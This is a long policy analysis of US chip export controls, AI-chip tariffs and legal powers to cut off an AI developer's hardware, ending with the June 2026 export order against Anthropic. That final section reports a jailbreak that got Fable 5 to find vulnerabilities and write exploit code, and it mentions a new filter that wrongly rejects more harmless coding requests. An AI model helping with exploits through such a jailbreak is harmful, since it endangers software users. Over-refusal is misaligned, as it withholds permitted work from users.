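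But the company couldn't freely buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. BIS repeated this in guidance in May 2026 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). Chinese companies could avoid this requirement by renting chips from a local owner, and they came to dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia (Garcia Herrero, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 2026).

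### What now needs a licence

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets a licence requirement that applies to the chips, not the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These countries include China, and US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Sellers and data centres must check who owns their customers, and BIS will judge licence applications case by case. Recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users, are exempt.

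The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the calculation is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The threshold is equivalent to about 95 servers, which draw little more than a megawatt. That is less than a twentieth of the GPUs that Meta used to train Llama 3. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. An operator can't easily avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings, because the rule counts capacity in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share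 resources and balance work as a single unit.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because the Commerce Department thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up somewhere else. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other senior officials. A country that tolerates evasion could face US import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

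Chinese companies might also have tried to replace rented Nvidia chips with chips they designed themselves and had made in foreign factories. The rule makes this harder by giving chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show that a factory doesn't need a licence to make their chips.

### Existing contracts and shipments under way

The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final rule", which let the Commerce Department act first and take comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

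Some shipments already on their way on 19 November don't need the new licence if they arrive by 21 December. Data centres that were already supplying a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

That penalty is a resupply cutoff, and most operators that want to grow would probably give up a Chinese customer to avoid it. BIS may have chosen this penalty because its legal position on machines already abroad is weaker. Many operators installed those machines when BIS's published opinion was that renting them out was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of those deployments "contestable".

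### The first three weeks

The first effects were on new equipment and finance. Bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. A Maybank strategist told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Dell and Supermicro had told customers there they couldn't ship servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

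SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm where Nanos and colleagues work, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. Suppliers could recover the delayed business if licences arrive, so this figure is best read as the amount disrupted so far. Malaysia has a lot at stake, having attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

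Other US measures were also making suppliers and lenders nervous. On 23 November the Commerce Department put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, which it had been investigating for supplying Chinese customers with US computing power. Congress was considering further export controls as part of the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*).

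Chinese developers have so far talked mostly about future effects. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the restrictions set "everyone back in China", but the specific harm he described was a possible delay to a future Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company could scale back its long-term target for data-centre expansion. The Maybank strategist expects new models to arrive significantly more slowly in the coming months. None of this is evidence that a developer has already lost a training run. Data centres have until February to get licences for their existing services, so Chinese companies could still be using most of the chips they rented before the rule.

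### How much Chinese companies could lose

Hutong Research estimates that foreign data centres supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing. Losing all of it would leave the firms with about 70% of their previous capacity, which is roughly the largest immediate loss they could face. If their capacity then grew 2.6-fold a year, the world's recent rate, they would recover in about four and a half months, but they can't currently buy chips that fast.

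The lost growth could be larger. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that the million H100 equivalents available to Chinese firms abroad would grow to 2.8 million during 2027. If every existing contract gets a licence but no new capacity does, Chinese firms would keep the first million and miss out on the projected increase of 1.8 million.

The loss would also hurt some developers more than others. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu invested early in data centres in China, but start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax might have to rent from these larger rivals, which are short of chips themselves.

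Enforcement has been far from complete. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If they were all H100s, at 1.45 kilowatts each, that would be about a million chips, or roughly as much computing power as Chinese firms were expected to be renting abroad at the end of 2026. The estimate relies on SemiAnalysis's own supply-chain data and could be well off, but even half that amount would be a serious failure of enforcement. An American developer under a cutoff would probably find it much harder to obtain that many chips unnoticed, because the US government could inspect its data centres and accounts.

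### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from 2 December 2026, estimates how different US policies would change the gap in computing power. The gap is the computing power installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese firms, wherever it is.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal with China that lets Chinese companies rent US computing power through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the US strictly enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 exports to China. In both, the result for 2030 depends heavily on how quickly China can increase its own chip production.

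| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group's strict scenario raises the 2027 gap from six to twelve, so enforcement has a large effect even before anyone knows how well Chinese factories will do. In 2030, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap than a deal at either rate of Chinese growth, but its effect is much less certain because the range of outcomes is much wider.

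Both scenarios assume that the US closes the existing leaks, including unregulated remote access. Rhodium Group thinks neither is the most likely outcome. It expects the US to follow an inconsistent middle path, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and influence in the White House is shifting, while Beijing keeps pursuing self-reliance.

The year that matters most depends on how AI research develops. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think AI systems may soon be able to build their successors, which would make a lead in 2027 especially valuable. Nvidia's Jensen Huang treats that ability as another step in ordinary AI progress. If he's right, the state of the Chinese chip industry in 2030 matters more.

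### Whether the rule will speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang and others argue that tighter controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips, and that the US would do better to keep them dependent on American ones. Based on Rhodium's numbers, whether this outweighs the benefits of strict enforcement depends on how much the controls would speed up Chinese production. If production would grow slowly under a deal but quickly under strict controls, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold either way, and the US would have given up the revenue without gaining a wider lead by then. If controls had only a modest effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement would still leave a much larger gap than a deal would.

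Some evidence supports the self-reliance argument. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes a Chinese analyst who says that a long halt in Nvidia's shipments could speed up the switch to domestic chips. Developers can already run DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Huawei systems. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, but one analyst it quotes concedes that the gap between the best Chinese and US models could last "for quite some time" and that China still lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines.

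The argument seems weak for the next year or two, because Chinese chip factories already had more orders than they could fill. SMIC's total monthly capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September, and that figure includes many chips that aren't for AI. Over five years, guaranteed demand could do more to pay for new factories and better software. But Beijing was already pushing developers towards domestic chips with its own import block, so much of that investment might have happened without the US rule.

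China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### What an American developer could still build abroad

A US developer that lost its deliveries at home might try to expand in other countries. Chips shipped straight from Taiwan to a data centre in Norway, for example, would not pass through US customs, but they would still be subject to US export law, because BIS claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make using American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that this authority still applies worldwide.

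Whether the developer currently needs a licence depends on where it wants to build.

| Location of the data centre | Licence for new advanced chips under the November rule |
|---|---|
| Most US allies | Generally not needed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Not needed for companies with US headquarters, if the seller files reports |
| Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Needed |

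The November rule restored an older licence requirement for Country Groups D:1 and D:4. This matters because the Gulf states have become important locations for AI data centres. OpenAI, for instance, announced plans in 2025 for a large site in Abu Dhabi. The US could stop such a site from growing by refusing licences or taking a long time to decide on them, without restricting imports or writing a new rule.

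Elsewhere, BIS would have to change the rules first. In the five newly restricted countries, it could withdraw the exemption for US companies, and it would already know from the sellers' reports where those companies' chips were. For allied countries, it could bring back something like the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that American companies could have applied for a single authorisation to build data centres abroad. BIS never enforced that rule and formally repealed it in November 2026, but it shows that US officials have been willing to require licences for American companies' foreign data centres too.

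### What changes for an American developer that rents

For now, an American company can rent as much foreign capacity as it likes. More may become available as data centres that lose Chinese tenants look for replacements. But a data centre that also serves Chinese companies above the threshold could lose access to new chips, leaving any American tenant that was counting on the site's expansion without the extra capacity.

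The foreign owner may also need a licence. The exemption in the five countries covers sales in which the final recipient or user is headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company that bought chips to rent to many customers would probably not qualify, while one that bought them for a single American developer might.

The US government could use the same method to cut off an American developer. BIS could require a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that supplied the developer with more than a certain amount of computing. Data centre owners that wanted more chips would have a strong reason to drop the developer as a customer. The developer could then lose machines it was already using, whereas a ban on imports would only stop it from getting new ones.

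Such a rule would be easier to challenge in court than the November rule, which rests on long-standing policy towards countries under arms embargoes. It also wouldn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad.

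## The US tariff on AI chips and the power to stop imports

The November rule can't stop chips bound for a data centre in the United States, so a cutoff inside the country would have to use import law or the government's power to direct domestic companies. The US already taxes some AI chips at the border, but the tariff exempts most domestic uses and doesn't cover the newest chips. Other laws can block a shipment, though Congress wrote none of them to keep hardware from one particular American customer.

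### What the January tariff covers

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports of a product after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. In January 2026 President Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on certain AI chips and the machines that contain them. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) gives the text of his proclamation.

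The tariff applies to products in three customs categories for computer processing units and computer parts, if they are or contain a chip in one of two performance ranges. US Customs and Border Protection lists these ranges in *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*. One range runs from 14,000 to 17,500 in total processing performance (TPP, the measure in the November rule), with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second. The other runs from 20,800 to 21,100 TPP, with bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second. The table applies these ranges to four chips, using rounded figures from the makers' specifications.

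| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside a range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No, too little bandwidth |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 8,000 | No, too powerful |

The tariff applies to the H200 but not to the much better GB200. White & Case explains this by the deal on H200 sales to China, which Trump had said he would allow if the government received 25% of the money. The government collects that share through the tariff when the H200s enter the US for testing.

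The proclamation exempts chips for seven uses inside the United States. Three of them matter most to an AI developer:

- Data centres, if the site needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI.
- Repairs and replacements.
- Research and development, which includes "development and improvement of prototypes and new processes".

The tariff's research exemption is defined broadly enough that a developer could plausibly claim it for a training cluster. The start-up exemption covers only companies with less than about $1.2 billion in annual revenue, which excludes the leading developers. The other exemptions cover consumer electronics, industrial equipment and the public sector.

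Processing units entered almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026, which Hsiao attributes to the data-centre exemption. The performance ranges were probably a bigger reason. Most new AI servers contain Blackwell chips or Google and Amazon designs that fall outside both ranges, so their importers don't owe the duty, regardless of how the machines are used.

### One shipment through customs

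Suppose a cloud company orders $100 million of H200 servers for a new 300-megawatt site in Texas, where an AI developer will rent them. A Taiwanese server maker assembles them in Mexico, and its American subsidiary is the importer of record. The importer first checks that the servers belong in one of the three customs categories, then compares the chip's specifications with the two ranges. The H200 falls within the first range, so the importer owes $25 million unless an exemption applies. North American free-trade treatment doesn't remove the duty, according to *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* (Gastelum, 2026), an article from a customs brokerage.

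The importer claims the exemption by entering the code for US data centres on the customs declaration, which brings the duty to zero. Its customs broker will probably want a signed statement first. One broker's form, Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), asks for a description of the goods, their tariff numbers and the exemption code. The importer can sign it for one shipment or for all shipments over a period. The form has no space for the address of the data centre or the name of the company that will use the machines.

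There is no published standard of proof for chips, so the best guide may be the rules for farm machinery, which gets a similar exemption. Customs makes importers of farm machinery keep and submit documents showing its actual use. Gastelum advises importers to get a statement, dated before the goods enter, from whoever decides how they will be used. In this example that is the cloud company, because the server maker may not know which customer will rent the machines. Customs can ask for the evidence long after the servers are running, then bill the importer for the duty and fine it for a false claim.

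### What has changed since January

In early August, Gastelum found that the tariff's original rate and exemptions were still in force. Most developments since January have been plans for broader measures.

Trump's proclamation gave the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative until 14 April to report to him on trade negotiations. It also gave Commerce until 1 July to update him on the market for data-centre chips, so that he could decide whether to modify the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the July update had still not appeared in late August. But the proclamation only required Commerce to inform the president, so he may have had the update for months.

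Negotiations with Taiwan produced an agreement, described in Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach*. It includes $250 billion of direct Taiwanese investment in the United States and ties better treatment under Section 232 to verified expansion of US chip production.

In August the administration was reportedly considering a second, broader tariff on servers, laptops and games consoles, without the data-centre exemption in January's tariff (Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed in early September that a broad chip tariff was coming and said that companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States would be exempt (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In late October CCIA, the industry lobby group, reported that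 the data-centre exemption was still under review.

The US is also preparing tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative ruled that it could act against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). The draft rates include 15% for Taiwan and South Korea and 18% for Malaysia and Thailand, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). USTR is also investigating Mexico, the largest source of AI servers, but has not yet made a finding.

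*301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) reports that the Taiwan draft would exempt servers, processing units, network switches and chips. The draft would tax power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers imported separately, unless they are for civil aircraft. A developer that repairs its own servers could therefore pay duty on a replacement fan but none on a complete new server. Comments close on 5 January 2027 and hearings start on 25 January, so the tariffs won't take effect before then.

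### What losing the exemption would cost

A 25% tariff on a $10 billion chip order would be $2.5 billion, but whether the buyer would owe it depends on which chips are in the order and how the government changed the rules.

| $10 billion order | Rules of January 2026 | Data-centre exemption removed | 25% tariff on all AI servers, no exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 servers | $0 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
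| GB200 servers | $0 | $0 | $2.5 billion |

Removing the exemption alone would therefore barely affect a developer that buys the latest chips. Even an H200 buyer might avoid the duty by claiming the research exemption, or the repair exemption if the machines replace broken ones.

The broad tariff would be expensive, but a rich developer would probably pay it. Nvidia reportedly charged Chinese buyers $27,000 for an H200, and the duty at that price is $6,750 a chip. Renting out an H100 at the December 2025 price brought in that much in about four and a half months, and an H200 should take less time. Anthropic spent twice the whole $2.5 billion on short-term computing in one quarter. The server maker or cloud company would pay the duty first, and its contracts would determine how much it could pass on.

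A developer with a fixed budget would grow more slowly. Its $10 billion would buy $8 billion of servers and pay $2 billion in duty, so it would get a fifth fewer machines. If it had planned to quadruple its chip stock in a year, it would end the year with 3.4 times its original stock, 15% less than planned. Its American rivals would pay the same duty and slow by a similar amount, so the tariff would mostly help competitors abroad.

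CCIA expects a much larger effect on the industry as a whole. It calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building data centres and put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. That estimate may be reasonable for projects with thin margins and nervous lenders, but it is less convincing for the leading developers, which already pay high prices because they can't get enough machines.

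Section 232 sets no maximum tariff rate. At a rate of 400%, a $10 billion budget would buy only $2 billion of servers, so the tariff would work almost like a ban. But every American buyer would face it unless the government found a way to charge one developer more than the others.

### Five ways to stop a shipment

Several laws allow the government to stop goods instead of taxing them. The table compares how each would work against an American AI developer.

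| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Can it target one developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban under Section 232 | Finding that imports threaten national security, already made for chips | President | Days | Untested, and would need a ban based on the final user |
| Customs detention | Doubt about whether goods may legally enter | Customs | Days | Only through the companies that import for it |
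| Exclusion order under Section 337 | Unfair competition, usually patent infringement | International Trade Commission, with a presidential veto | Usually well over a year | Can name companies, but turns on the product and not on who uses it |
| Emergency ban | National emergency over a foreign threat | President | Same day | Yes, if foreigners have an interest in the deal |
| Allocation order under the Defense Production Act | Scarce goods that national defence needs | President, usually through an agency | Days or weeks | Yes, through orders to its suppliers |

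A Section 232 ban would have the shortest legal route, because the Commerce Department has already finished its investigation of chips. Jimmy Carter used the law to stop imports of Iranian oil in 1979, and Ronald Reagan used it to stop imports of Libyan oil in 1982. Both bans were based on the oil's country of origin. No president has used Section 232 to block goods because of who would receive them, as a ban on servers for one American company would do.

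Customs can detain goods without a presidential decision. It has five working days to release or detain goods after importers present them for inspection. If it reaches no decision within 30 days, the law treats the goods as excluded. The importer can then protest, and can sue if customs doesn't answer within another 30 days. So a shipment could be stuck for about two months before a judge sees the case. If a developer was quadrupling its stock of chips each year, a two-month stop would leave it with about 21% fewer chips than it would otherwise have had.

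Officers still need a legal reason to keep the goods out. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act probably offers the most flexible one. Under it, customs presumes that anything with a component from China's Xinjiang region is inadmissible, and it has held up many electronics shipments for this reason. A server contains thousands of parts, and tracing them all takes time. But if the reason were a pretext, the importer would have a good chance of proving it, especially if identical servers for other customers were getting through. Chinese officials kept out the H200 by telling customs agents it wasn't permitted, but American officials would have to defend such an instruction in court.

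### The Apple Watch ban

The best example of a border ban against a large American company is the ban on some Apple Watches, which began with a private dispute. In June 2021 Masimo, a Californian maker of medical devices, complained to the US International Trade Commission that the watch's blood-oxygen sensor infringed its patents. The commission is an independent agency that can ban imports under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930. In October 2023 it ruled for Masimo and ordered customs to exclude the infringing watches.

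The president then had 60 days to overturn the order for policy reasons. The Biden administration declined, and the ban took effect on 26 December 2023, two and a half years after the complaint. An appeals court paused it the next day but let it resume on 18 January. Apple switched off the blood-oxygen feature on new watches and kept selling them. In August 2025 customs approved a different design, which does the calculation on the owner's iPhone, and the feature came back.

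The case shows that a company's goods can be stopped at the border even if the company is American and very wealthy. But it's a poor model for a resupply cutoff. Apple designed the watch, put its name on it and controlled the imports, so the commission could name Apple. An AI developer typically does none of this with its accelerators. If an Nvidia chip infringed a patent, it would infringe it in every customer's servers. A federal appeals court also held in *Kyocera v. International Trade Commission* (2008) that the commission's ordinary orders bind only the companies named in the case, so a patent owner would have to name the server makers too.

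Apple could also change the watch to avoid the ban. A developer whose only fault was being the customer would have nothing to redesign.

### Emergency powers after the Supreme Court's ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most US sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can block transactions in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. He can do this the same day and can target individual companies.

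In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The ruling didn't affect the chip tariff, which rests on Section 232, or the president's power to prohibit imports, which IEEPA mentions explicitly. The president can't use IEEPA to put a 5% tariff on a server but may still be able to use it to keep the server out entirely.

A president who wanted to use IEEPA against an American developer would have two problems. First, the threat must come substantially from abroad. If he worried that a company in San Francisco was training a dangerous model, he would need a foreign connection, such as evidence that a foreign government was stealing the company's models. Second, the law covers only deals in which a foreign party has an interest. A Taiwanese company selling a server has such an interest, but a deal to rent machines that Amazon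 already owns in Virginia may not involve any foreigner. IEEPA could therefore be used to stop a delivery while the developer remained free to rent more capacity at home.

The government has used IEEPA against American organisations before. After the September 2001 attacks, the Treasury froze the assets of several American charities that it accused of financing terrorism abroad, and courts upheld much of this. But in 2012 a federal appeals court found that the Treasury had violated the rights of one charity in Oregon by failing to give it adequate reasons.

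### Allocating chips under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president power over goods and services inside the country. He can require companies to put defence orders ahead of others and can allocate scarce materials. The act's implementing rules let officials order a company to stop using materials for one purpose and divert them to another. In April 2020, during the Covid pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the act to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

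An order to Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud company could redirect the machines that a developer was expecting. Under the act, a company that broke its contract with the developer to comply with the order would not be liable for damages. The act covers services and facilities as well as materials, so an order could in principle apply to rented computing as well as to new servers.

The Defense Production Act lets the president control distribution in the civilian market only after finding that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips are scarce at the moment. The government would have a better case if it wanted the developer's machines for its own defence work than if it only wanted the developer not to have them. A military demand for computing could have much the same effect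 as a deliberate cutoff, for a reason that courts are used to accepting. The power can also lapse, because Congress renews the act for limited periods.

### Why one developer is hard to single out

Customs papers need not name the AI developer, so officials may have to target the company that imports the machines it uses. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cloud company imports 100,000 accelerators a month and rents 20,000 of them to the developer. Stopping all of the company's imports would also block 80,000 accelerators a month meant for other customers.

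It could stop only 20,000, but then the cloud company could still give the developer its usual 20,000 and make other customers wait, so the developer would lose nothing. An import measure can change how many machines the cloud company has, but only a limit on the company's contract with the developer can control who uses them.

The January proclamation offers a partial way to identify the user. After consulting customs and the International Trade Commission, the commerce secretary can introduce "end-use certifications" by publishing a notice in the Federal Register. Importers might then have to name the data centre and its main customers to get the exemption. But the tariff doesn't cover newer chips such as Blackwell, so importers of Blackwell servers would have no reason to certify anything unless the government first extended the tariff to them. There is some precedent for deciding exemptions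 firm by firm. From 2018 until 2025, the Commerce Department ruled on individual companies' requests to import particular steel products without paying the Section 232 tariff.

Shipments to buildings dedicated to one developer are easier to block. Anthropic plans to lease most of the chips at its Anthropic Direct sites, and if it is the only tenant, customs could hold everything addressed to those sites. This would harm few others apart from the partners and lenders who paid for the buildings. Anthropic's attempt to depend less on the big cloud companies could therefore make it easier for the government to cut off. Anthropic could respond by expanding in shared data centres instead, though probably at a higher price.

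To prevent that, the government would need to copy the November rule's approach and limit how much computing each cloud company could supply to the developer. The Defense Production Act might support such a limit inside the United States, and Congress could certainly pass a new law to impose one. The limit would also need to cover rentals through intermediaries, or the developer could rent the same capacity from a reseller.

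Amazon and Google would have mixed reasons to cooperate because they both invest in Anthropic and compete with it. They could easily use the extra machines.

Informal pressure might work faster than any of these orders. Under Lutnick's plan, companies that commit to US manufacturing would get relief from the broad tariff, and officials would have to judge which commitments were good enough. A server maker or chip company waiting for that decision would be reluctant to annoy those officials by supplying a developer they were trying to weaken. The Supreme Court limited such tactics in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), ruling that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing somebody for their speech. A developer would still struggle to prove that a supplier had dropped it under pressure and not for ordinary business reasons.

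### Whether a court would step in early

A developer would want a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the measure while the case continues. A judge considers whether the developer is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money can't repair later, and how an injunction would affect the government and the public. A tariff is hard to suspend because the government can refund it. The developer has a better argument when the government blocks imports of the machines, because a payment two years later can't restore its position against its rivals.

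Courts have rarely interfered with Section 232. In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court let the president double the tariff on steel from Turkey alone, though singling out a country is much easier to defend than singling out an American company. Using Section 232 to cut off one buyer would be even more novel than using it to collect a share of Nvidia's sales to China, which one law firm thinks would be a "novel use" of the law, according to Mondaq's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors Critical Minerals Announced*.

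Winning a case doesn't guarantee quick relief. The Court of International Trade ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in May 2025, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting them during the appeal, and the government did so until the Supreme Court ruled almost nine months later. Disputes over individual exemptions can take even longer. In *Slip Op. 26-4*, decided in 2026 under a 2023 case number, the trade court rejected an importer's claim that its computer boards qualified for an exclusion from Section 301 duties. The boards belonged to one of the three customs categories that the chip tariff now covers.

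Courts have blocked other emergency measures much sooner. In August 2020 Trump ordered bans on the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat under IEEPA, and judges suspended both in September, before they took effect. The judges relied on free speech and on an exception in IEEPA for information, so those cases would help a chip importer only a little.

A more recent case is closer to a cutoff. In March 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, a federal judge in California suspended the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military work. The judge found that the government had probably been retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

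A court therefore looks unlikely to grant an early injunction against a tariff or ban that treats all buyers alike, but fairly likely to grant one against an order that names one American company on weak evidence. An order backed by a well-documented security case would be much harder to block. Even if a court granted an injunction, it would restrain only the government, and suppliers that have other dealings with the federal government might still deliver slowly.

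### How far American production escapes the border

The United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to the January proclamation. That figure covers all types of chips. The share is probably lower for the most advanced AI chips, because their memory and packaging come mainly from Asia.

Even a server assembled in Texas around a processor made in Arizona therefore depends on imported parts. Memory chips on their own fall outside the January tariff's three categories, but a new ban could easily include them.

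A developer would escape border controls only if its suppliers made the processor, memory and package in the United States, and they can't yet do this in nearly the volume it needs. They may get closer over the next few years, partly because the government is offering tariff relief to companies that build plants there. Each new plant would reduce the imports that customs could hold, but the chips would still be subject to the Defense Production Act, which applies in the same way to a factory in Arizona and a warehouse at the border.

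## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest AI models without a licence. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. This use of export law against an American AI developer worked much faster than a resupply cutoff could. But the order covered models, whereas export law gives the government far less control over chips that one American company sells to another inside the country.

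### From the launch to the lifting of controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for cyber defence. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release (Reuters, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

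Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Administration officials say the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic disputes this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the company's tests of other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the problem down, but its account is more specific than the officials'.

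The two sides also disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said it hadn't taken the request seriously. The source replied that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can offer to fix a fault without agreeing to withdraw its main product within 90 minutes.

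Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That night, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to end access for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reports. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic's staff then met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable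 5 returned the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists these terms. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and some of its computing capacity for government testing and research. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless coding requests more often.

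It is hard to tell how much of this the order achieved. Anthropic had already been giving the government models to test for nearly two years, and it describes its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The filter is the clearest concession, because Anthropic built it to block behaviour the company considered harmless.

### How a letter to one company created a licence requirement

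Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence for a particular kind of transaction. The Commerce Department can send one without first issuing a general rule, and it normally keeps these letters private. It has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter was unusual because it covered foreign nationals from every country.

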